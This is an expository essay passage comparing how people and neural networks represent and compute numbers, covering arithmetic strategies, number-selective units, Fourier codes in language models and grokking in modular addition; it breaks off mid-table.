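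People who only have to judge whether an answer is right can sometimes avoid the calculation. Ashcraft and Battaglia found in 1978 that people reject a wrong sum faster when the sum is far off, so 6 + 7 = 19 is easier to reject than 6 + 7 = 14. In 1984, Krueger and Hallford found that people also reject a wrong sum faster when its parity is wrong. An even number plus an odd number is odd, so parity rules out 14 as the answer to 6 + 7, but not 15.

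When people check multiplication, they may rely on their familiarity with even answers rather than a parity rule. Lochy and colleagues found in 2000 that people were slow to reject false even products, including when both numbers being multiplied were odd and the rule would have excluded an even answer. The researchers suggested that people are more willing to believe an even answer because three quarters of products are even.

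Average times can also mislead, because a model can fit them and still be wrong about most of the individual calculations. The psychologist Robert Siegler found that one child uses several strategies on similar problems, and often on the same problem. When he and Jeff Shrager gave preschoolers the same sums twice, the children changed strategy about a third of the time. In a 1987 study, Siegler found that Groen and Parkman's model, in which children count on from the larger number, fitted children's average times well, although the children reported using that strategy in only about a third of trials.

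In Siegler and Shrager's account, each problem has links of different strengths to several possible answers, so 5 + 3 may lead to 8 but also to 7 or 9. The child searches memory and gives an answer if its link is strong enough. If a few attempts fail, the child counts. Each answer the child gives, right or wrong, strengthens its link to the problem. A counting algorithm therefore gradually fills in a lookup table, which can include wrong answers.

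### Do adults retrieve small sums or count very fast?

Most psychologists think that adults have memorized the answers to the smallest sums. In 2013, Barrouillet and Thevenot proposed instead that adults still count to solve these sums, but so fast that they don't notice.

For the 2016 study, they and Uittenhove selected 51 students who said they retrieved practically all sums up to ten. Retrieval times should hardly depend on the size of the numbers, but when the students added two different numbers no greater than 4, each extra unit in either number added about 45 milliseconds, from 720 milliseconds for 2 + 1 to 918 for 4 + 3. The rise was steeper for students with low scores on memory tests than for those with high scores, as one would expect if each step used working memory. For most other sums up to ten, the size of the numbers made no difference.

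The researchers suggest that a person solving 3 + 2 holds the 3 in mind as three items, moves one step along the number sequence for each item, then takes two more steps to reach 5. They think this works only up to four because people can attend to only about four items at once.

In *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, Chen and Campbell (2017) found several problems with this account in the same data. Both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take five steps, but the students were 48 milliseconds faster at 1 + 4. Chen and Campbell also saw no real boundary at four. Times kept rising for sums up to 8, including those with a 5 or a 6, and then dropped at 9 and 10. Sums to ten are well known to be easy, and Chen and Campbell suggested that sums to nine might benefit from being close to ten.

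They also showed that retrieval can produce a steady rise in response times. In Campbell's 1995 simulation, stored facts compete, and those with similar answers compete most. Larger answers are proportionally more similar, so they take longer to retrieve. The simulation does no counting, but its times for the 12 disputed sums correlated at 0.96 with the students' times.

Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, replied that the boundary disappears only if one ignores the sums to 9 and 10. When they removed just the sums to 10, the times for the remaining problems with a larger number were still flat, with a slope of 1 millisecond per unit, whereas Campbell's model predicts a rise there too. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't explain the difference between 1 + 4 and 2 + 3.

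Both accounts can produce similar times, so the effect of practice is a more useful test. Practising a procedure should make a person faster at every problem that uses it, while practising a stored fact should help only with that fact. Chen and Campbell describe a series of experiments in which adults who practised some small sums got no faster at others. For example, practising 4 + 3 didn't help with 3 + 2. The method could detect procedures, because practice did carry over between problems such as 3 + 0 and 8 + 0, and between problems such as B + 5 = G, in which people count through the alphabet. Practice didn't carry over between problems that involve adding 1, which should be the easiest to solve by fast counting, although people did get faster when the same problems were repeated.

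Newer evidence is mixed on whether people come to retrieve the answers to small sums from memory or to count automatically. In *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023) scanned 128 people, ranging from eight-year-olds to adults. In the youngest children, many of whom still counted, a parietal region responded more to larger sums. This effect grew with age, but only when both numbers were 4 or less. The researchers argue that a switch to retrieval would have moved the effect to other regions. Competition between stored facts might also produce a response that grows with the sum, but it is not obvious why the effect would then stop at 4.

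In *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, Andras and Macizo (2026) found that sixth graders still took longer as sums got larger, both among very small sums and among those just above them. They take this as evidence for retrieval, because under the counting theory children would solve the two groups by different mechanisms. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) presents a model in which counting and retrieval develop together, and the model uses whichever is likely to be faster. It reproduced the results of adults who learned alphabet arithmetic over three weeks, and neither method took over completely.

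The transfer experiments seem to me the wrong place for certainty, but they favour retrieval for most small sums.

The dispute also concerns only 12 sums. Even if Barrouillet and Thevenot are right about all of them, a counting procedure that stops at four is not a general algorithm for addition.

### Can people say how they did it?

Both sides rely on people's reports of their own methods, and these reports are informative. In the Geneva experiment, the share of students who reported retrieving a sum predicted its average time better than any property of the numbers did (r = −0.90). *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, a study of 106 Dutch children, found that most reports were consistent with the children's speed and errors.

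Reports are less reliable for finer distinctions. A person is unlikely to notice steps that take 45 milliseconds each, so "I just remembered it" could describe either retrieval or very fast counting. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* warns that the wording of the instructions can lead people to report more or less retrieval.

Asking people how they solved a sum can also change how they solve it. To avoid this, Uittenhove and colleagues waited until the timed trials were over before asking. But Chen and Campbell point out that the students had practised every sum six times by then, and may have remembered answers they had worked out the week before. A few slow calculations among the supposed retrievals would be enough to create a problem-size effect.

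### Estimating without calculating

In 1992, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed the *triple-code model*, in which adults represent numbers in three forms: written digits, words and approximate quantities. People translate between the three but use them for different tasks. They work with digits in written calculation, recall multiplication tables as strings of words ("seven eights are fifty-six"), and use the approximate number system to compare and estimate. If the model is right, brain damage could destroy one of these abilities and spare another.

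Dehaene and Laurent Cohen had described such a patient in 1991. The man had severe language problems and accepted 2 + 2 = 5 as correct, but easily rejected 2 + 2 = 9. On its own, this case might show only that exact arithmetic is harder and fails first. In 2003, however, Lemer and colleagues compared two patients with opposite impairments, which a single scale of difficulty can't explain. One, with damage to the left parietal lobe, was very slow at approximation and worse at subtraction than multiplication. The other, whose dementia mainly affected the left temporal lobe, could still approximate but was worse at multiplication than subtraction.

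The link between exact arithmetic and language is less certain. A few patients can still calculate despite severe language problems. People may need words to learn arithmetic facts and procedures, but not for every later calculation.

In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested ten French speakers and 55 speakers of Mundurukú, a Brazilian language with words only for the numbers one to five. Even the word for five is approximate. Mundurukú speakers used it for only 28 per cent of displays with five dots, and also used it for six to nine dots.

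In one task, participants watched two large sets of dots go into a can and judged whether the total was larger or smaller than a third set. The Mundurukú were as precise as the French, and every Mundurukú group got at least 80 per cent right, including adults and children who spoke no other language and had never been to school.

In the exact subtraction task, participants saw up to eight dots go into the can and some come out, then pointed to the number left (none, one or two). The Mundurukú were nearly perfect when the first set had fewer than four dots. When it had eight, they got 49.6 per cent right, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The French did well throughout. Pica and colleagues measured a Weber fraction of 0.17 in the Mundurukú. A person with that Weber fraction who subtracted one rough estimate from another would get about 48 per cent right if the three answers were equally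 common. So the Mundurukú seem to have understood the task and estimated the answer.

Pica and colleagues think the Mundurukú lack a counting routine, since they have a word for five but don't use it to mean exactly five. The French participants also had far more schooling, so the comparison can't separate the effects of number words, counting and practice with arithmetic. But it does show that people can add and subtract approximately without being able to do so exactly.

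### Faulty procedures with correct parts

People who are taught a written procedure sometimes learn a faulty version of it. In 1978, the computer scientists John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many of children's subtraction errors are systematic. A child may carefully follow a procedure that contains a fault, which Brown and Burton called a *bug*, and anyone who knows the bug can predict the child's wrong answers.

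One common bug appears when a child has to borrow from a zero. In 305 − 128, the correct answer is 177. A child with this bug works as follows:

1. In the units column, 8 is larger than 5, so the child needs to borrow. The next digit is 0, so the child skips it, reduces the 3 to 2, and calculates 15 − 8 = 7.
2. In the tens column, 2 is larger than 0, so the child borrows again, reduces the 2 to 1, and calculates 10 − 2 = 8.
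3. In the hundreds column, 1 − 1 = 0. The answer is 87.

The child knows when to borrow and gets every single-digit subtraction right. But in the first borrowing, the child takes 100 from the hundreds column and adds only 10 to the units, so the answer is 90 too small. The same child would correctly solve every problem without a zero in the top number.

Brown and Kurt VanLehn explained such bugs in 1980 with what they called *repair theory*. A child who has never learned to borrow from zero gets stuck and improvises, using steps that work elsewhere. Different repairs give different answers to the same problem:

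| What the child does when stuck at the zero | Answer to 305 − 128 |
|---|---|
| Borrows from the next column instead | 87 |
| Adds ten to the units without reducing anything | 187 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger (8 − 5) | 183 |

VanLehn later found that some children switched between bugs, sometimes within a single test. This makes sense if they have one gap in their knowledge and patch it in different ways, but it is harder to explain if they learned each bug as a separate rule. Repair theory doesn't explain every error, since children also make slips and misremember facts.

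A rough estimate would show that the worst of these answers, 87, is wrong, because 300 − 130 is 170, about twice as much. But children who can estimate don't necessarily use estimates to check their written work. The bugs also show why finding a correct borrowing step, in a child or a network, doesn't establish that the whole procedure is correct.

Most adults calculate in their heads with a mixture of stored answers and shortcuts, which gives some support to the idea that a learner trained on many sums will end up with such a mixture. People learn the general column methods from teachers and usually need paper to keep track of the steps, much as a language model can use its chain of thought. Children do find one general algorithm largely by themselves, which is to count on from the larger number. This works for any two whole numbers if the child can continue the number sequence, but 4,712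 + 3,856 would take 3,856 steps.

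## Do trained networks represent quantity as people do?

When people estimate large quantities, their error grows in proportion to the quantity, and some neurons in their brains respond most strongly to a particular number. Neural networks show both patterns, including some networks that were never trained to judge number. But different mechanisms can produce the same patterns, so the similarity alone doesn't establish that networks represent quantity as people do.

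### Networks that look at dots

In 2012, Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi trained a network on images of 1 to 32 rectangles. *Once upon a time there was complex numerical estimation*, a commentary on their work, reports that each image was 30 × 30 pixels, and *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* reports that there were 51,200 images. The network was not given the number of rectangles in each image. It learned only to reconstruct the images from its own internal state.

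*An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (Zorzi and Testolin, 2017) describes a neural network in which units in the deepest layer became sensitive to number. Some responded more strongly as the number of rectangles rose, and others more weakly. The researchers then trained a simple extra layer to compare quantities. Its choices followed Weber's law and were about as accurate as an adult's.

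Units in an early layer of the network each respond to something at one location in the image. The network adds up their responses, but the total depends on the size of the objects as well as their number, so the network corrects it using a signal for the overall area the objects cover.

The test was easy, however. *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity* (2018) criticises it because the objects never varied in shape, colour or orientation, and their sizes stayed within the training range. The rectangles also never overlapped, although objects in real scenes often do.

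Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network for a different purpose: sorting 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "wolf spider" and "necklace". They trained it until it correctly sorted about half of a new set of photographs. Then they removed the part that names the category and showed the remaining network 336 images of 1 to 30 dots. To separate number from appearance, they used three kinds of image. One had dots of random size and spacing, another kept the total area and density constant, and the last used different shapes within an outline of constant area.

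Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) responded differently depending on the number shown but not the kind of image. Each responded most strongly to a particular number, much like neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex. Units tuned to larger numbers responded to a wider range of numbers, but the width of that range was roughly constant on a logarithmic scale.

The researchers fed the responses of these units into a small second network and trained it to judge whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It made more errors when the two numbers were close together and when both were large. When it answered wrongly, the units responded less strongly to their preferred numbers, as also happens in monkeys.

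### Number units without any training

Nasr and colleagues concluded that number sense could arise from learning to recognize objects, but Jang, Kim and colleagues soon found similar number-selective units in untrained networks. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), they shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to destroy the effects of training. They found that some units still responded most strongly to particular numbers.

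Gwangsu Kim and colleagues published the full study in 2021. According to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), these units' responses were enough to compare numbers of dots, even when the total area or size of the dots suggested the wrong answer. The team traced the units' number preferences to earlier layers, where some units respond more as the number rises and others respond less. A later unit that happens to receive both kinds of input can respond most strongly to a number in between.

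Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, doubted that these were number units. Nasr and colleagues had used seven images for each combination of number and kind of image. When Zhang and Wu used 20, the share of number units in an object-recognition network fell from 9.6 to about 2 per cent, and at 80 it reached zero. With seven images, 12.8 per cent of the units in an untrained network also passed the test for number units.

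They blame the small number of images compared with the number of units. But chance alone can't explain the original result, because only about one unit in a hundred, or 376 units rather than 3,601, would pass the test for an effect of number by luck. The weakness is more likely in the other half of the test, which required a unit to show no significant effect of the kind of image. A real effect of dot size or spacing is easy to miss with seven images but becomes visible with 80, and the unit no longer qualifies. So the units may well carry information about number, but mixed with information about other features.

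*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) supports this reading. It finds number-tuned units in both an untrained AlexNet and one trained on photographs, and both networks compare numbers of dots well above chance. The trained network is clearly better when number conflicts with other quantities in the image, but only slightly better otherwise. So finding number-tuned units is a poor test of whether a network has number sense, and learning to recognize objects seems to help a network separate number from the quantities that usually vary with it.

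People don't completely separate number from other visual features either. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) gave people and networks the same comparison task, with images that let them measure the influence of other visual features. In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019), number had the largest influence on the choices of both people and networks, but other features also affected them.

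Zorzi and Testolin see a parallel between network training and child development. Newborns can tell two sets apart when the ratio of their sizes is 3 to 1, six-month-olds when it is 2 to 1, and ten-month-olds when it is 3 to 2. Before any training, a network with built-in filters for detecting spots could already compare numbers well. Training on images of objects then made its comparisons more precise and less dependent on other visual features.

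Evolution can take the place of learning in such a simulation. Zorzi and Testolin describe an artificial world in which 200 agents, each controlled by a small network, searched for food. Agents that collected more food were more likely to pass on their network's settings. Many evolved to choose the larger of two amounts, and did best when the amounts were far apart. But about 20 per cent of the final population chose at random, apparently because an agent could collect plenty of food by deciding quickly instead of carefully. The simulation skipped the hard part of the visual problem by giving each agent the amount of food directly, as a number of active inputs.

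### Training on number

Zhang and Wu also trained a network to name the number of dots. It learned from 9,600 images and got 95.6 per cent of new images of the same kind right. Accuracy fell to 64.2 per cent when the size of the dots varied by 50 per cent more than in training, a change that a person would hardly notice.

The network's accuracy stayed high up to four objects and then declined, which looks like subitizing. As with people, though, easy ratios could account for much of the success with small sets. The network could choose only among 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 30, so four differed from its nearest alternatives by a ratio of at least 1.5, while 28 and 30 differed by a ratio of about 1.07. Nobody gave the network the kind of test that Revkin and colleagues gave people, which used the same ratios for small and large sets.

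In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) tracked the units that respond to number before such training to see whether they become the basis for what the network learns. Their network had already learned to recognize objects. Its four layers were modelled on successive areas of the brain, ending with the intraparietal sulcus, a region involved in number. Before training on number, it correctly named the number of dots, from one to nine, 13.1 per cent of the time, close to the 11 per cent expected from guessing. After training, it was right 99.6 per cent of the time.

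In the last layer, 2.9 per cent of the original number units kept their preferred number, 17 per cent switched to another, and 80 per cent stopped responding to number alone. Disconnecting the units that kept their preferred number from the output did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers disconnected all the other units instead, accuracy fell to 25 per cent.

Mistry and colleagues conclude that the original units aren't critical. The result is a little less striking because the survivors make up only about 0.2 per cent of a layer of some 25,000 units, which can easily work without those 50. It is more surprising that so few could do better than guessing. Still, if the original units were a foundation for learning, more of them should have kept their roles. Most units in the trained layer (86 per cent) responded to both number and other features of the image, so accurate naming doesn't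 require units that respond to number alone.

Training also gave the layer as a whole an orderly structure. When the researchers reduced its activity to a two-dimensional map, the numbers one to nine formed an arch. One dimension followed the size of the number and the other its distance from the middle of the range. The researchers compare this to how people use the midpoint as a landmark when placing numbers on a line. However, this mapping method often bends a simple ordered sequence into an arch, so the comparison needs some caution.

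All these networks take in a whole image at once. In 2024, Jessica Thompson and colleagues published a network that instead processes a scene as a series of glimpses. One stream receives the contents of each glimpse and another receives its location, a division modelled on two pathways in the primate brain. The network learned to count objects of kinds it had never seen. Zhang and Wu's network handled that sort of change badly, and keeping location separate from appearance may explain the difference.

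Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can also answer counting questions by recalling what a picture usually contains instead of counting. In 2025, An Vo and colleagues tested leading models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. The models counted correctly only about 17 per cent of the time and tended to give the familiar number. The pictures were designed to mislead and models have improved quickly since, so this is weak evidence about how well current models count ordinary objects.

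### Keeping count

Counting a sequence requires a different kind of representation, a number that changes as each item arrives. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such a number in small networks, using a task adapted from research on people whose language has no exact number words. The network reads 1 to 20 item tokens and then a signal, after which it must produce the same number of response tokens and stop. It never sees a numeral. The researchers left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to check that the networks could handle them too.

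Some of the networks were recurrent. They read one token at a time and store what they retain from earlier tokens in a single internal state. The researchers compared these networks with two short programs. An *up-down* program adds one for each item, subtracts one for each response and stops at zero. An *up-up* program counts items and responses separately and stops when the counts are equal.

To find out which program a network matched, the researchers applied interchange interventions to directions in the network's state instead of individual neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons, and an automatic search finds the combination that works best. Suppose a network has read three items, and the researchers replace its value along the "count" direction with the value from a run with eight items. If the direction holds the count, the network should produce eight responses.

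When the items and the responses used different tokens, the recurrent networks matched the up-down program best. Looking only at individual neurons would have been misleading. In one 20-neuron network, two neurons closely followed the count, but swapping their values had the predicted effect only 40 per cent of the time. Swapping the value along a single direction that drew on all 20 neurons had the predicted effect 83 per cent of the time.

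This count is not exactly like a variable in a computer program, because swaps worked less well for larger counts and for larger changes in the count. The researchers note that people also find large numbers harder, and suggest that practice may explain the resemblance. A network that counts to 20 has to pass through 3 on the way, so it gets more practice with small numbers.

The results were harder to interpret when items and responses used the same token. Neither program fitted well until the researchers allowed a more flexible search, and then both fitted more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers with enough freedom to choose how they read a network's state can find two different programs in it.

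Small transformers solved the same task without a running count. At each step they summed over the whole sequence, with each item worth 1 and each response worth −1, and stopped when the sum was zero. They gave the same answers as the recurrent networks.

Carey and Barner argue that representing exact numbers depends on counting with words. These networks learned something like an exact count without number words, although training corrected them on every token, which no child experiences. The up-down program is an algorithm for any quantity, but the networks only had to apply it to quantities up to 20.

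### Five ways to write 47

Language models learn about numbers mostly from numerals in text, and researchers have found several codes for numbers in the models' internal states. The simplest is a number line, a direction along which the state moves steadily as the number grows. The line can be evenly spaced or compressed, with large numbers closer together. A digit code instead represents the 4 and the 7 of 47 separately.

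A *Fourier feature* places a number on a circle. For a circle of period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, with coordinates

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

On a circle of period 10, adding 1 moves a number a tenth of the way round, so 47 shares its position with 7, 17 and every other number that ends in 7. A model can also treat 47 as a string of characters.

| Code | 47 in that code | Examples of numbers with a similar code |
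|---|---|---|
| Even number line | 47 steps from zero | 46, 48 |
| Compressed number line | log₁₀ 47 ≈ 1.67 (10 is at 1, 100 at 2) | 46, 48, both relatively closer than 6 and 8 are to 7 |
| Base-10 digits | 4 tens, 7 ones | 46, 48, 37, 57 |
| Fourier, period 2 | 180° | 1, 3, 5 and all other odd numbers |
| Fourier, period 5 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17 |
| Fourier, period 10 | 252° | 7, 17, 27 |
| Fourier, period 100 | 169.2° | 46, 48, 147 |
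| String of characters | "4" followed by "7" | 41, 97, 147 |

The codes overlap, since placing a number's last digit on a circle of ten is the same as using a Fourier feature of period 10. The circles of period 2 and 5 together also determine the last digit. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. None of these three circles distinguishes 47 from 97, so a model that used them would also need a number line, a longer period or a separate code for the tens digit to tell such numbers apart. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a generalized helix, which combines a line with several circles.

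Evidence for the number line comes mainly from probes. In 2025, Fangwei Zhu and colleagues reported that linear probes could recover the value of a number from language models' internal representations. Hilal AlQuabeh and colleagues measured the spacing between numbers in such representations and found it compressed, roughly like the logarithmic scale often proposed for people. But n and log n rise together, so a probe trained to predict one will partly predict the other. The compression may also come from the training text, where small numbers are much more common than large ones.

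Amit Levy and Mor Geva argued in 2025 that language models represent each base-10 digit of a number separately, on its own circle. They had noticed that models' wrong answers often differ from the right one in a single digit instead of clustering around its value. A person estimating 347 might say 340 or 355, but a model that misrepresents one digit could just as easily output 947. Levy and Geva found the digits with probes, then changed the models' internal states to check that the digits affected the answers, which makes their case stronger than probes alone would.

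Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from psychology and asked language models to judge how similar two numbers were. Two distances together accounted for the answers. One was numerical distance on a compressed scale, and the other was the number of characters one would have to change to turn one numeral into the other. By the second measure, 47 is closer to 97 than to 50. Telling the models to treat the numerals as numbers weakened the influence of the second measure but didn't remove it. The researchers also found signs of the same mixture in the models' internal states, as well as in their judgements.

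### Why different models learn the same periods

Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that the vectors language models assign to number tokens contain strong Fourier features with periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same periods in nearly everything they examined, including large transformers, models with other designs, and the much simpler word vectors that came before language models. The periods even appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

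That last finding is a problem for much earlier work. Researchers detect these features with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the vectors vary with each period. If e(n) is the vector for the number n, and there are N numbers, the transform at period T is

F = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) · exp(−2πi n/T).

A large value of F, or *spike*, shows that numbers with different last digits have different vectors on average, but not that the model can identify the last digit of any particular number.

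A simplified version of an example from Fu and colleagues' proof shows the difference. Each number from 0 to 99 gets a code of A × (last digit) + B × (first digit). With A = 1 and B = 0.01, 47 becomes 7.04 and 56 becomes 6.05, so the last digit is easy to read. With A = 1 and B = 1, the numbers 29, 38, 47 and 56 all become 11, so the last digit can no longer be read from the code. Yet the spike at period 10 is exactly as large as before, because changing the last digit by one still changes the average code by one.

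Real networks can differ in the same way. Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of text. A linear probe recovered the last digit from a transformer's number vectors about 87 per cent of the time. For an LSTM, an older recurrent design, the probe did no better than chance, although the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. The LSTM's design caused the failure, and adding connections that let information bypass a layer largely fixed it.

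The researchers then altered the training text to find out where a readable last digit comes from:

| Training text for the transformer | Last digit read correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| No more than eight numbers in each sequence | 79% |
| Only one number in each sequence | about 50% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 36% |
| Every number replaced by a random one | about 10% (guessing) |

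The spikes were nearly identical in all five cases. Models therefore seem to learn the last digit from the words and other numbers around a number, while the frequencies alone are enough to produce the spikes. The readable code also proved useful when the researchers then trained two of these models on long additions. The model that had learned from the original text improved markedly faster than the one that had learned from random numbers.

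Training on arithmetic alone can produce the same periods. Fu and colleagues trained new transformers on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into three-digit blocks. Each block of the answer is the sum of two blocks and perhaps a carry, minus 1,000 if the total reaches 1,000, so 700 + 600 leaves 300 in its block. The models had to learn this wraparound calculation, which suits a circular code, and all of them developed readable periods of 2, 5 and 10. When the sums were small enough to fit in one block, nothing wrapped around, and the code varied with the random starting weights and the training method.

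Changing the base of the numerals changed the periods the models learned, which were 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. People have ten fingers and write numbers in base 10, which leaves traces in their texts. A language model's circles of ten probably come more from this human convention than from any general fact about quantity. Fu and colleagues compare the result to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but became similar under similar pressures.

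### The same number from text and from an image

People learn to connect three dots, the word "three" and the numeral 3. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, asked whether a language model uses the same representation of a number however it arrives at that number. They gave Gemma4-12B, a Google model that accepts text and images, addition and subtraction problems with numbers below 100. The model might arrive at 52 by calculating 17 + 35 from typed text or 91 − 39 from a picture of the typed problem.

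For each combination of format and operation, the researchers searched for a set of 22 directions, late in the model, along which swapping in the model's activity from another problem would change its answer to that problem's answer. These swaps worked between 69 and 86 per cent of the time. Directions found with text had much less effect on image problems, and vice versa, averaging 53 per cent of the effect of a format's own directions. When the researchers rotated and rescaled the changes to fit the other format, that figure rose to 91 per cent, while a random rotation failed. The relations between numbers are therefore nearly the same in both formats, apart from rotation and scale.

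Gemma4 writes its answers one digit at a time, so the likeness might only reflect the digit it is about to write. To check, the researchers separated 9 directions that directly affect the next digit from 13 that don't. Changing those 13 hardly affected the next digit. For pairs of answers that begin with the same digit, such as 52 and 57, the change left the first digit alone but altered the second as predicted 78 per cent of the time. The model had therefore worked out at least part of the second digit before writing the first.

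Fourier features mattered less here than earlier work suggests. The directions that best matched them produced 23 per cent of the full effect in Gemma4, compared with 84 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. A code that a Fourier transform finds in two models may therefore matter much less in one than in the other.

The images also contained numerals, not sets of objects. The experiment shows that the model connects printed and typed numbers. This is closer to reading the same number in two fonts than to seeing that there are 52 coins on a table.

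### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Language models can also reproduce a familiar pattern in human comparisons, apparently for different reasons. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models with 4 to 32 billion weights to choose the larger of two lengths or masses without writing out any steps. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close, as people do when comparing sets of dots.

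For quantities with numerals r₁ and r₂ and units of size s₁ and s₂, the correct answer depends on the sign of

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂).

The base-10 logarithm of the ratio of 110 cm to 1.2 m is −0.04, the sum of 1.96 from the numerals and −2 from the units, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. A model with an approximate sense of length would convert both quantities to a common scale and make errors because the two estimates overlap. Alternatively, it could weigh the larger numeral, 110, against the larger unit, the metre. If it used only those two facts, it would have to give the same answer for 130 cm and 1.2 m as for 110 cm and 1.2 m, even though 130 cm is longer than 1.2 m.

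To decide between these accounts, the researchers tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B, one of the models, would prefer each answer. Across all comparisons of metric lengths, the true difference explained 69 per cent of the variation in its preferences, and the two crude cues explained 82 per cent. Among close comparisons, where one quantity was at most about 1.6 times the other, the true difference explained 2 per cent and the cues 76 per cent. The errors were therefore systematic, which one would not expect from a noisy estimate of length.

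Sasaki and colleagues also swapped internal directions representing the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. This changed the model's answers as predicted more often than swapping directions representing the two lengths on a common scale. The result suggests that the model compares numerals with numerals and units with units before combining the results. A method with these steps could still be exact, because adding the two exact differences gives the formula above, which is always correct. The evidence for a heuristic is that the model uses the differences crudely. The researchers accept that their tests only rank the explanations they tried, and that a better one may exist.

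### People and networks side by side

| Pattern | In people | In networks | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close quantities are hard to compare | Sets of dots | Dots in vision networks, units of measurement in language models | Similar tuned responses in vision networks; **behaviour only** in language models |
| Small sets are almost exact | Up to about four objects | Up to four objects in Zhang and Wu's number-trained network | **Behaviour only** |
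| Single cells or units prefer a number | Neurons in the temporal lobe | Units in trained and untrained vision networks | Internal responses, though many units also respond to size or spacing |
| Matching a quantity exactly | Counting, usually with number words | A running count in recurrent networks, a fresh sum at each step in small transformers | **Behaviour only**, as far as anyone has tested |
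| Small numbers are more distinct than large ones | Estimates of quantity | Compressed number lines in language models | A similar scale, perhaps because both meet small numbers more often |
| Numbers in base 10 | Taught numerals and place value | Digit codes and circles of period 10 in language models | The notation people invented, which models learn from text |

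## Can a small network trained on one task learn a complete algorithm?

A network trained on a single kind of sum is much easier to analyze than a language model. The clearest results come from addition modulo a fixed number p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. With inputs from 0 to p − 1, there are only p² possible sums, so researchers can test a network on all of them. That leaves no larger, untested sums where the network could differ from addition, as quus does.

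In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums for training and the rest for testing. After about 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network had memorized them but still did badly on the others. Around pass 10,000, its accuracy on unseen sums rose rapidly to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this late, sudden generalization, called *grokking*, in 2022.

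By the end of training, the network's average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) was about 0.00000024 on unseen sums. A single wrong answer would have made it more than 300 times higher, so the network must have got every unseen sum right, which a table of memorized sums couldn't do.

### Adding with angles

For each number from 0 to 112, the network stores several Fourier features. A feature of frequency k has period p/k, so it places the number n at an angle of 360° × kn/p on its circle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the method with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line. On a circle, a total that passes p wraps around to the correct remainder.

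For example, 7 + 8 modulo 11 is 4. On the circle of frequency 1, each number is 32.7° past the one before. The number 7 is at 229.1° and 8 is at 261.8°. These angles add up to 490.9°, which is one full turn plus 130.9°, the position of 4.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves, only their sines and cosines. To add two angles, it needs a pair of identities from school trigonometry. With w = 2πk/p, they are

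cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The attention and MLP layers compute these products. Attention can multiply because it scales the vectors it moves, and the scale depends on a and b. The network then compares the result with every candidate answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

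This equals 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these values over a few frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

For 7 + 8 modulo 11, with frequencies 1 and 3 weighted equally, the scores are as follows (rounded after adding):

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
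| 3 or 5 | 0.84 | −0.14 | 0.70 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.42 | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| 1 or 7 | −0.14 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0 or 8 | −0.65 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 9 or 10 | −0.96 | −0.65 | −1.61 |

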